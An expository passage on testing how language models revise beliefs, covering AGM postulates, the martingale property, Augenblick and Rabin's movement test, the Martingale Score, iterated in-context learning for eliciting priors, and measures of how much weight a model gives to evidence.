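An assistant that keeps someone's calendar may record that a colleague is in Lima without attaching a probability. The standard theory of how to revise such beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their 1985 paper and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the field. AGM represents beliefs as sentences and sets out postulates, or rules, for how those beliefs should change when a new sentence arrives.

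Suppose the assistant believes that Ana is in Lima and that the office lift is broken. The message "Ana has a cold" contradicts neither belief, while "Ana is in Paris" contradicts the first.

| Postulate | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new sentence | After "Ana is in Paris", the assistant believes that she is there |
| Consistency | Do not hold contradictory beliefs, unless the new sentence contradicts itself | It stops believing that she is in Lima |
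| Inclusion | Add only what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence | After "Ana has a cold", it does not conclude that she has cancelled her meetings |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, just add it and its consequences | It adds the cold to what it already believed |
| Preservation | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, keep all the old beliefs | It still believes that Ana is in Lima and the lift is broken |
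| Extensionality | Treat logically equivalent sentences alike | "Ana and Ben have colds" has the same effect as "Ben and Ana have colds" |

These postulates require little when a message contradicts an old belief. After the message "Ana is in Paris", an assistant could forget about the lift and everything else it believed, and still satisfy all six.

They also cover only one revision at a time. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision, which the same example can illustrate:

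- If a later message implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. "Ana is in France" followed by "Ana is in Paris" has the same result as "Ana is in Paris" alone.
- If a later message contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one again makes no difference. "Ana is in Paris" followed by "Ana is in Rome" has the same result as "Ana is in Rome" alone.
- If a message alone would convince the assistant of something, it must still believe it when it was told so beforehand. Suppose "Ana's phone is on a French network" would convince it that she is in France. If it first hears that she is in France and then hears about the phone, it must still believe that she is there.
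- If a message alone would not make the assistant reject something, it must not do so when the assistant was told it beforehand. Suppose "Ana has left Peru" would leave open whether she is in France. Then this message must not make the assistant rule out France after hearing that she is there.

The rule about contradictory messages can give odd results. Suppose the assistant believes that the lift is broken. It is then told "Ana is in Paris and the lift is working again", and later "Ana is in Rome". The second message contradicts the first as a whole, so the rule requires the assistant to go back to believing that the lift is broken. Most people would still believe it is working. A model that breaks this rule may therefore be behaving sensibly, and the tester has to look at the individual case.

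*AGM-Bench (2026)* turned both sets of postulates into 2,400 artificial reasoning problems and tested seven language models on them. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. In the benchmark, these mean making the smallest necessary change and leaving unrelated beliefs alone, respectively. This version of Preservation is stricter than the classical one, and the assistant that forgot about the lift would violate it.

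When models had to revise their beliefs several times, they failed in two opposite ways. They kept using information that a later message had withdrawn, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. In the example, the first failure would be booking Ana a restaurant in Paris after learning that she was in Rome, and the second would be forgetting that the lift is broken. A score that only counted wrong answers would not distinguish changing too little from changing too much. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) is a related test built from conversations that add or retract information over several turns.

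The reasoning models in *AGM-Bench*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models did, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Since a model that handles the first revision well may handle later ones badly, a tester who wants to know how it will behave late in a long conversation still has to test it with a long series of revisions.

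## Testing a series of beliefs when the correct answer is unknown

A model that follows an election campaign might give a new credence every week without estimating how probable each poll or scandal was under either result. Without the true likelihoods or the model's own, the tester cannot calculate what any single posterior should have been. A long record of credences can still reveal faulty updating, because every Bayesian's credences satisfy a rule that does not involve the likelihoods.

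### Why the next change should be unpredictable

An observer has drawn one red chip from one of the 70/30 bags, so its credence that the bag is mostly red is 0.7. Before the second draw, it can calculate how each possible result would change that credence. Another red chip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and would raise the credence to 0.845. A blue chip has a probability of 0.42 and would return the credence to 0.5. The weighted average of these two credences is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, the observer's current credence.

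A Bayesian's expected future credence in a claim equals their present credence. This is called the martingale property. To prove it in general, let C be the claim and e any piece of evidence that might arrive.

1. The posterior after e is P(C and e) / P(e).
2. To average the possible posteriors, multiply each by the probability of its evidence, P(e). This cancels the denominator and leaves P(C and e).
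3. Add these up over every possible e. The total is P(C), the prior.

A Bayesian's current credence equals the average credence they expect to have later. This rule doesn't depend on the likelihoods, so it is the same for chips, polls and rumours. If a model's credences of 0.7 fell to 0.6 on average by the following week, the tester could suspect a fault without reading the news, because a Bayesian who could foresee that fall would already be at 0.6.

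A single change can still be more likely in one direction. An observer who assigns a probability of 0.95 will probably rise slightly next, but a small chance of a large fall balances this. The size of a change can also be predictable, as when everyone knows that the votes will be counted on Thursday.

In the pneumonia example, the tester weighted the model's posteriors by the model's own probabilities of a fever and no fever. With a record of real credences, the tester instead averages over many series, so each outcome is weighted by how often it occurs. This works only if events happen about as often as the model expects, and they can happen much more or less often than that.

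### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Checking whether the average change is zero is a weak test, because a model that swings too far in both directions can pass it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a more sensitive one. An earlier working paper of nearly the same title, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), sets out the proofs, simulations and data at length. The test compares two quantities:

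movement = sum of (next credence − current credence)² over the series

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

The uncertainty of a credence p, measured as p(1 − p), is highest at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, the expected movement in credence equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain.

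Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the equality. The claim is that both will land heads, so the credence starts at 1/4 and the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The four possible sequences of tosses are equally likely.

| Tosses | Credences | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 + 0 = 1/16 |
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
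| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 + 0 = 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. The answer is always known after the second toss, so uncertainty falls from 3/16 to zero on every path. Movement therefore equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, though not on any single path.

A little algebra shows why they match in general. For one step from credence p to credence q,

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

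The first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the martingale property makes the second factor average zero. The difference is positive when credences above 0.5 tend to fall and those below 0.5 tend to rise, so the excess movement that the test detects is a tendency for credences to drift back towards 0.5.

The changes have to be squared because a Bayesian's credence can move up and down in tiny steps, so there is no limit on the total distance it can cover. With squares, even one series can be suspicious. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 0.25, so movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold from 5 to about 2.07 and suspect that the true figure is nearer 1.31.

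Low movement in a single series of beliefs is never suspicious by itself. Suppose a politician will win unless a ruinous gaffe occurs, and has an even chance of getting through the 100-day campaign without one. If no gaffe occurs, an observer's credence in victory rises from 0.5 to 1 in daily steps of less than a percentage point, and the total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is about 0.003. This happens in half of such campaigns. In the other half, credence drops to 0 when the gaffe occurs, and these large drops bring the average movement across all campaigns up to 0.25.

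### Which biases produce too much movement

Overreaction to evidence and neglect of the prior both produce excess movement, while underreaction and overweighting the prior produce too little. A model that neglects the prior gives its earlier credence too little weight, so it drifts back towards 0.5. Overreaction exaggerates changes in both directions, but it can have a similar effect because the exaggeration is larger when the evidence goes against the model's current view. For example, if the credence is 0.2 and a signal is right 80% of the time, the ideal observer moves to 0.06 or 0.5, while a model with an evidence coefficient of 2 moves to 0.015 or 0.8. The model overshoots by 4 or 5 points when the evidence agrees with its view and by 30 points when the evidence disagrees, so its average posterior is 0.27, closer to 0.5 than the 0.2 it started from.

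Augenblick and Rabin simulated reasoners who start with a belief of 0.5, receive 20 signals that are each right 75% of the time, and then learn the truth. The table gives average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction, a ratio that is 1 for a Bayesian. In each column, the other coefficient stays at 1.

| Value of the coefficient | Ratio if it is the prior coefficient | Ratio if it is the evidence coefficient |
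|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.27 |

Mild base-rate neglect has a large effect on the ratio because the reasoner underweights its prior again at every step. Giving the prior too much weight has a small effect, and the ratio turns back up when the prior coefficient reaches 1.25. The ratio alone cannot identify the bias, because a value of 1.15 could come from a prior coefficient of 0.95 (base-rate neglect) or an evidence coefficient of 1.15 (overreaction). If the tester can calculate the ideal credences, the final uncertainty distinguishes the two. Overreaction leaves a reasoner more certain than the ideal observer, while base-rate neglect eventually leaves it less certain.

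The movement test can also catch errors that a calibration check misses. A calibration check compares stated probabilities with outcomes, for example by counting how many of the claims rated at 70% came true. The system in the first section that used only the latest chip would pass, because the bag is mostly red 70% of the time when the system gives a credence of 0.7. But over 20 draws it switches between 0.7 and 0.3 so often that its expected movement is about 1.3, while its uncertainty falls by only 0.04.

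### Human forecasters and a baseball algorithm

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting tournament in which 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They added the actual outcome to the end of each series. The ratio was 1.20, so the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Random reporting error could produce the same ratio only if a forecaster whose true credence was 0.5 typically reported a number about 13 points away from it, which seems too much for people typing in their own opinions.

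Differences between forecasters matter more than the average for identifying dispositions. People with high excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too. The correlation was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, whose scores are less noisy. The two halves covered different events, so something about the person must have carried over. No comparable study has split a language model's series into halves this way, although it would be easy to do.

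The test also works on a system that holds no ordinary opinions. FanGraphs gives each team's chance of winning a baseball game after every play, apparently by looking up how often teams in the same situation won in earlier seasons. In 11,753 games from 2006 to 2010, its ratio was 0.93, which means slightly too little movement. The deviation was tiny, but across more than 900,000 probabilities it was far too consistent to be chance. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that old seasons may be a poor guide to new ones. If a late lead has become safer, the algorithm's estimate for the leading team starts too low and then climbs predictably. They found the deviation without relying on any knowledge of baseball or reading the algorithm's code. Someone testing a commercial language model is in a similar position.

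### Models that supply their own evidence

The first prominent martingale tests of language models did not use real events. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) described a drug company that has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. The model predicts the result for patient 51, adds it to the prompt, predicts the result for patient 52, and so on. These invented results add no information about the drug, so the predicted recovery rate, averaged over many such continuations, should be the same for patient 100 as for patient 51.

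In the simplest experiment, the models received the results of 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then continued the sequence. Most stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian for 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further tosses, more of them left that range. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

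That conclusion is strictly correct, but a long continuation is a severe test. If a model has a 1% chance of lapsing at each step, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100, and each lapse stays in the prompt as evidence. Falck and colleagues kept most of their sequences short for this reason. They also suspected that instruction training had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse. Jang and colleagues later found that such training makes models repeat their most likely answer instead of sampling, which is consistent with that suspicion. The models Falck and colleagues tested, which also included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old.

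Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, as did training the model to be consistent. Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

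Self-generated evidence is useful because the model's own probabilities determine which evidence arrives, so the martingale property must hold for a Bayesian even if its view of the world is wrong. But the test shows only whether the model's predictions are consistent with one another. It can't show whether the model would overrate or ignore outside evidence, such as a laboratory report or news story.

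### The Martingale Score

A model that reasons in writing can also change its credence without receiving anything new. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models tend to argue themselves further into the view they began with. Their score is the slope M in a regression:

change in credence = M × prior + constant

For a Bayesian, M is zero. A positive M means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern called entrenchment. With M = 0.1, for example, a credence of 0.9 changes by 0.04 more than a credence of 0.5. A negative M means that credences tend to fall back from the extremes, as they do after overreaction.

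The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and paper acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, a system prompt to doubt their opinion, or one to argue only for it. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a credence after each step.

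With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic. It averaged 0.04 per step on forecasts, 0.09 on paper decisions and 0.10 on the Reddit questions. Independent random errors in the credences cannot explain this, since they push the slope below zero.

The prompts changed the scores less than one would expect if the scores measured stubbornness. The overall average was 0.082 with the prompt to argue one side, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the prompt to be critical. All three negative scores came from paper decisions under the one-sided prompt, which should have produced the most entrenchment. He and colleagues also conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. It did so in the forecasts, but on paper decisions debate scored higher than step-by-step reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons.

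The score also may not describe the reasoning model's own credence, because the judge, GPT-4o, was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer after reading each step. Other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, so the reasoning probably did become more one-sided from the reader's point of view. This agreement doesn't establish that the reasoning model's own credence rose by the same amount.

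Set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. A set-up with a score of zero did slightly better than answering 50% to every question, while one with a score of 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues call this link causal, but they compared different set-ups, controlling statistically for the model, prompt and type of reasoning, so some other factor could cause both one-sided reasoning and poor forecasts. They did not find the same link for paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance depends partly on luck.

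### A wrong starting point can look like a bias

A Bayesian might give a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 claims when only 50 are true. As evidence comes in, its credence rises to 1 for the true claims and falls to 0 for the false ones. Its average credence drifts by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, although every update was correct given the prior. If it learns each answer in a single step, its average movement is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, more than four times the initial uncertainty of 0.09, so a tester would report gross overreaction.

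The proof of the martingale property weights each posterior by the probability the Bayesian itself assigned to the evidence. This Bayesian expected favorable evidence for nine claims in ten and got it for five, so its actual average posterior differs from the one it expected. It updated correctly from initial beliefs that were wrong.

The Martingale Score has the same weakness, and it can err in either direction. If we add 100 claims that the same Bayesian starts at 0.1, half of them true, those credences rise by 0.4 on average, and the slope across all 200 claims is −1. A cautious Bayesian might start at 0.6 on claims of which 80% are true and at 0.4 on claims of which 20% are true. Its credences move to averages of 0.8 and 0.2, so the slope is +2, which looks like extreme entrenchment even though the Bayesian's only mistake was starting too close to 0.5.

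Some of the positive scores that He and colleagues found could have arisen because a model hedged at first, then recalled relevant facts as it reasoned and moved towards a firmer and better answer. This explanation looks weak for forecasts, because such reasoning should have improved accuracy, but larger scores went with worse accuracy. It remains possible for the Reddit questions, which have no outcomes to check the answers against.

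The cleanest remedy is to make the prior accurate. If the prompt states that 90% of the bags are mostly red, the tester should fill the shelf accordingly. For real questions with known outcomes, the tester can group the series by starting credence and reweight them so that the share of true claims in each group matches that credence. In the first example, each true claim gets a weight of 1.8 and each false one a weight of 0.2. The final credences then average 0.9, and the drift disappears. If the model misjudged the evidence, there would still be a drift after reweighting. If the outcomes are unknown, the tester has to go back to weighting posteriors by the model's own probabilities for the evidence, or to letting the model generate the evidence.

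Small errors in the prior matter much less. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, a reasoner with a prior of 0.6 when the correct prior was 0.5 failed the movement test in 6% of samples of 100 series each, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

### Noisy reports can look like overreaction

Random error in a reported prior, which can pass for base-rate neglect in Grether's regression, also distorts the Martingale Score. A report that is too high by chance tends to come before a fall, because the error does not repeat. For a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly, the resulting slope is

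−(error variance) / (true variance + error variance)

If the true priors have a variance of 0.04 across questions and the reports add an error variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of ten percentage points), the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2 even without any bias. An error of that size is plausible, since two identical calls to Qwen3-8B typically differed by nearly ten points in Jhang's test.

Errors in the reports also inflate measured movement. Each change is the difference between two reports, each with its own error, so each step adds twice the error variance, or 0.02 here. Over ten steps this adds 0.2, almost as much as a Bayesian starting at 0.5 should move in a whole series. Smaller errors have little effect. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, errors that kept 95% of reports of a 0.5 credence within a band ten points wide raised the ratio only from 1 to 1.02. Rounding to the nearest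 5% changed it by at most 5%, in either direction.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out a correction. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of experiments over ten rounds to find, for example, the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. After each round, another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that each ingredient belonged to the best recipe. To remove the effect of noise from the slope, the researchers used the report from one round earlier as an instrument:

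corrected slope = Cov(next − current, previous) / Cov(current, previous)

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The error in the previous report is unrelated to the errors in the current and next ones, so it drops out. For movement, two successive changes share one error with opposite signs, so they multiplied the changes together, averaged the products to estimate the noise, and subtracted it.

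In a test on a simulated Bayesian agent with noisy reports, the two corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement per step from 0.024 to −0.001. Without them, both tests would have wrongly classified a perfectly rational agent as irrational.

The real models still overreacted after the correction, in every round and with every type of prompt, so noise was not the whole explanation. A wrong prior might also contribute, since the correction does not adjust for one. Credences changed about three times as much in the first update as in later ones, as they would for a Bayesian that started with overconfident beliefs about chemistry. But the pattern also appeared when the prompt disguised the chemistry as a choice among cars, trees and animals, which gave the models little to be overconfident about.

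A tester with access to identical copies of a model can use a simpler correction. The repeat calls that measure the noise floor supply two independent reports of each prior. The tester can use one report to calculate the change and the other as the prior in the regression. In the example above, the false slope of −0.2 then becomes zero on average. This correction needs only one update per question, while Akke and colleagues' instrument needs at least three successive reports. Neither method works if the errors are related, as they may be when a judge fills in a whole series of credences in one reply.

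The entrenchment that He and colleagues found is compatible with the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found. Models in the first study had only their own reasoning between one credence and the next, while those in the second received new experimental results every round. A model might become more entrenched in its opinion as it reasons and still overreact to new data, so a report of either tendency should specify whether the model received new evidence between credences.

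### How many series to collect and what a pass can miss

Augenblick and Rabin estimated how often their test detects a mild bias when each signal is right 75% of the time.

| Reasoner | 10 series | 30 series | 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coefficient 0.85 | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Evidence coefficient 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Prior coefficient 0.95 | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Prior coefficient 1.2 | 38% | 76% | 100% |

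The usual alternative, a test for correlation between successive changes, detected the first three of these in only 14% to 24% of samples of 100. Ten series are still nearly useless for detecting mild biases. Extrapolation from the first row suggests that an 80% chance of detecting an evidence coefficient of 0.85 would require about 150 series. The series also have to be independent. Fifty runs on one election all reflect the same surprises, so they provide much less information than single runs on fifty elections.

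Using too few series can also cause false alarms, because the significance calculation assumes that the average roughly follows a bell curve. With signals that are right 95% of the time, the test wrongly rejected a Bayesian in 35% of samples of ten series. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3 across all series. If every series ends with the truth known, that takes about 12 series when beliefs start at 0.5 but 34 when they start at 0.9, because there is less uncertainty to resolve.

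A model can pass this test without responding properly to the evidence. If it ignores the evidence and never changes its answer, its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, so they match perfectly. Adding the true outcome to the end of each series detects some such models, but not one that always answers with the correct base rate. A model can also update coherently about the wrong thing, as Karkar and Chopra found when a model forecast a trucking show instead of an academic programme. The tester therefore also needs to check that supporting and opposing evidence move the model in opposite directions.

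The tests miss other errors because of how they are calculated. Steps that start at 0.5 contribute nothing to excess movement, since 2p − 1 is then zero, so a model that jumped from 0.5 to 0.75 on every question, whatever the evidence, would pass the movement test. The Martingale Score doesn't detect when a model raises all its credences by five percentage points, because the regression's constant term absorbs the shift. The average change in credence is a weak test on its own, but it would detect both errors.

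Overreaction and underreaction can also cancel out. Odds on 286,257 sporting contests on the betting exchange Betfair gave a ratio of 1.05, close to the balanced value of 1, but Augenblick and Rabin note clear overreaction early in the contests and underreaction later. Splitting each series into an early and a late part before running the test would separate the two errors, though each part would then need enough movement by itself.

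## Measuring starting assumptions and how firmly a belief is held

A model that reasons correctly from a wrong prior can look biased, so it helps to know what the model assumed before it saw any evidence. Asking it for a single probability doesn't show how firmly it holds that belief.

### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

Iterated in-context learning infers a model's prior from a chain of its answers. The tester shows the model some data and asks what produced it. The tester then generates new data from the answer, shows only the new data in a fresh conversation, and repeats the process. A Bayesian that samples from its posterior affirms a claim in 37% of its answers when its credence in the claim is 0.37. After enough rounds, such a reasoner gives each answer with a frequency equal to its prior probability for that answer.

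The 70/30 bags make a small chain. Suppose a model's prior is 0.2 that the bag is mostly red. A red chip raises its credence to 0.37 and a blue chip lowers it to 0.10. If the model has just answered "mostly red", the tester draws a chip from the mostly red bag, and the chance that the model gives the same answer again is

0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.29

If it has just answered "mostly blue", the chance that it switches to "mostly red" is 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.18. Repeating the calculation shows how quickly the opening answer stops mattering:

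| Round | Chance of "mostly red" if the chain opened with "mostly red" | Chance of "mostly red" if it opened with "mostly blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.287 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

Both columns approach 0.2, the prior that the tester wanted to find, because each chip carries little information about the previous answer, while the model applies the same prior in every round. Once 20% of the answers are "mostly red", red chips appear as often as they should under the model's prior. By the martingale property, its average posterior is then 0.2, so the share of "mostly red" answers stays there. In the continuations that Falck and colleagues studied, by contrast, every earlier result stays in the prompt.

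In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 on each of several topics. In the lifespan chains, the prompt gave a man's current age and GPT-4 predicted how long he would live. The next prompt gave an age drawn at random between 1 and that prediction. Other chains covered the length of poems, the baking time of cakes and the reigns of pharaohs. GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier chains run with people, though Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the two by eye from published graphs. People overestimate pharaohs' reigns, apparently because they assume modern lifespans, but GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

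A recovered prior should also predict answers outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, then compared its judgements with Bayesian calculations that used different priors. The recovered prior predicted these judgements little better than a uniform prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes on, the correlation with GPT-4's judgements was 0.86 using the recovered prior and 0.85 using the uniform one. For proteins that switch genes off, the recovered prior gave a higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error (0.27 against 0.26).

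The researchers also used the method on events that models often decline to forecast. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. Each prompt gave the year of an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, which they drew uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer. The dates depend on that choice, because a chain settles on the prior only if the tester generates data in the way the model assumes. If the tester in the bag example drew chips from 60/40 bags while the model assumed 70/30, the chain would settle at 0.22 instead of 0.20. That error is small, but the error in the forecast dates is unknown because nobody knows what spacing GPT-4 assumed between milestones.

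### When the chain reports something else

The assumption about sampling is harder to satisfy. In one set of Zhu and Griffiths's chains, GPT-4 was given the result of ten coin tosses and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The predicted share of heads then became the coin's probability of heads for the next ten tosses. Most chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, as chains of human participants do. Taken literally, this result would mean GPT-4 assumed that most coins land the same way nearly every time.

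Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a system with no such belief would produce the same pattern. Suppose the system repeats the observed share, as Carnap's rule does with L = 0. After seven heads in ten tosses, it predicts 70 in a hundred. Ten new tosses generated from that prediction might give six heads or nine, and the system then predicts 60 or 90 in a hundred. The number of heads keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 10 and stays there, because a predicted share of 0 or 1 generates only tails or only heads. A chain that starts with seven heads in ten ends at all heads with probability 0.7.

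This suggests varying the opening count as a check, because the ending depends on that count if the system repeats what it saw, but not if it samples from a posterior. Cui and Yu did this for six models. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like a system that repeats the observed share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and the two Claude models' answers centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o ended near all heads from every start, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at all heads. Cui and Yu do not read this as a belief that coins always land heads, although the chain had passed their check.

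A chain can also pass the check and still give the wrong prior. If the model with a prior of 0.2 always names the likelier bag, it answers "mostly blue" after a red chip and after a blue one. Every chain then ends at "mostly blue", so the tester concludes that the prior is 0. This risk is serious for current assistants, given the sampling failures that Jang and colleagues found. The tester can avoid it by asking the model for its credence, which is 0.37 after a red chip, and making the random draw outside the model.

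The chain also has to run long enough to settle. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that theirs settled after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the topic. Other chains may not settle so soon. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase or translate a text. Some chains fell into a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones for as long as they ran.

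Researchers have since extended the approach to models that process images. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) changes one feature of a stimulus at a time and keeps or discards the change depending on which of two options the model chooses. The human version of this procedure relies on people choosing options in proportion to their preferences, so a model that always picks its favourite would again distort the result.

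### Equal predictions that rest on unequal evidence

A belief formed from evidence in the prompt raises the same question of firmness. An ideal observer that follows Laplace's rule predicts heads with probability 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. Another head raises the prediction to 0.60 after the short record but only to 0.51 after the long one. The content of the belief, meaning what it predicts now, is the same for both records. Its weight, meaning how many new observations that prediction is worth, is 2 for the short record and 40 for the long one. (Engineers also call a network's trained parameters weights, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

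How firmly a model holds a belief shows only in how it responds to new input. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds a general test on this idea, called forked futures. A model reads a text, and the researchers save its internal state before choosing what to ask next. They then continue from that state in several ways and record the probabilities of the model's responses to each. Two states count as equivalent only if these probabilities are close on average across all the continuations. For example, two computer programs may hold the same number in a memory slot now but different numbers after the next instruction, so a question about the current number cannot distinguish them.

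Ma and colleagues used the test to check whether one compact internal code is used in many later operations. In the two models they examined closely, a shared code described the responses more concisely than separate codes did. They also tried the method on 16 small networks whose structure they knew, and it identified 14 correctly. Its results hold only for the continuations tried, because a new one could still distinguish two states that had looked equivalent.

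Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, turned this approach into a measure of weight. They give a model some old evidence about a coin, add new tosses, and fit its final answers to

final answer = c + a × π + S × κ

The weight is then

w = m × a / S

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the share of heads that the old evidence conveys, and κ is the share of heads in the new tosses.
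- m is the number of new tosses.
- a is the slope on the old evidence, or how much the final answer would rise if π went from 0 to 1 while κ stayed fixed.
- S, the sensitivity, is the corresponding slope on the new tosses.
- c is a constant that absorbs the starting expectation and any fixed lean towards heads or tails.

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, Laplace's rule divides by the total number of tosses plus two, which is 82. The slopes are therefore a = 64/82 = 0.78 and S = 16/82 = 0.195, and the weight is 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, the number of old tosses. A model with a = 0.55 and S = 0.35, which is close to what the largest models in the study did, has a weight of 16 × 0.55/0.35, or about 25, so it treats the 64 old tosses as if there were about 25. If half of the old tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are, the ideal observer's prediction rises from 0.50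 to 0.55. A model with these slopes that also starts at 0.50 rises to 0.59.

Some models pull all their stated probabilities towards the middle, and dividing the slopes removes this source of error. If this pull halved both of the ideal observer's slopes, its answers would move half as far and it would seem to underreact, but w would still be 64.

The same fit can measure the firmness of the starting assumption. Without old evidence, an ideal observer whose prior is worth w₀ tosses has S = m/(w₀ + m), so

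w₀ = m × (1 − S)/S

The uniform prior in Laplace's rule is worth 2 tosses. The estimates from the models that Li and colleagues tested implied priors worth about 7 tosses for Qwen3.8-27B, 8 for Qwen3-32B, 20 for Qwen3-8B and 887 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they used the probabilities Llama gave to the next toss, its prior was worth only 14 tosses. This formula uses S alone, so the compression that cancels out of w does not cancel here, and a readout that barely responds to anything looks like an extremely firm prior.

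### What 64 tosses are worth

Li and colleagues gave models beliefs about a coin in six ways. An ideal observer would assign a definite weight to each, except for a reported rate, whose weight depends on the source.

| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The old tosses written out in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
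| Reported rate | A source's claim about the chance of heads, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on the source, and collapses if the tosses contradict it |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain chance of heads | Unlimited |
| Steering | A record, plus an artificial change to the network's internal activity | That of a record with the same content |
| Transplant | Activity copied from a record of 64 tosses into a record of 8 | 64 |

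The study used two readouts. The continuation is the probability of heads as the next token. The estimate is the model's stated answer, either to "how many heads do you expect in the next hundred tosses?" or to a question about the chance that the next toss is heads. For an ideal observer, all of these would imply the same probability of heads. The study covered nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The researchers ran six of them locally, so they could read token probabilities and alter internal activity. For the three largest, they had only sampled estimates.

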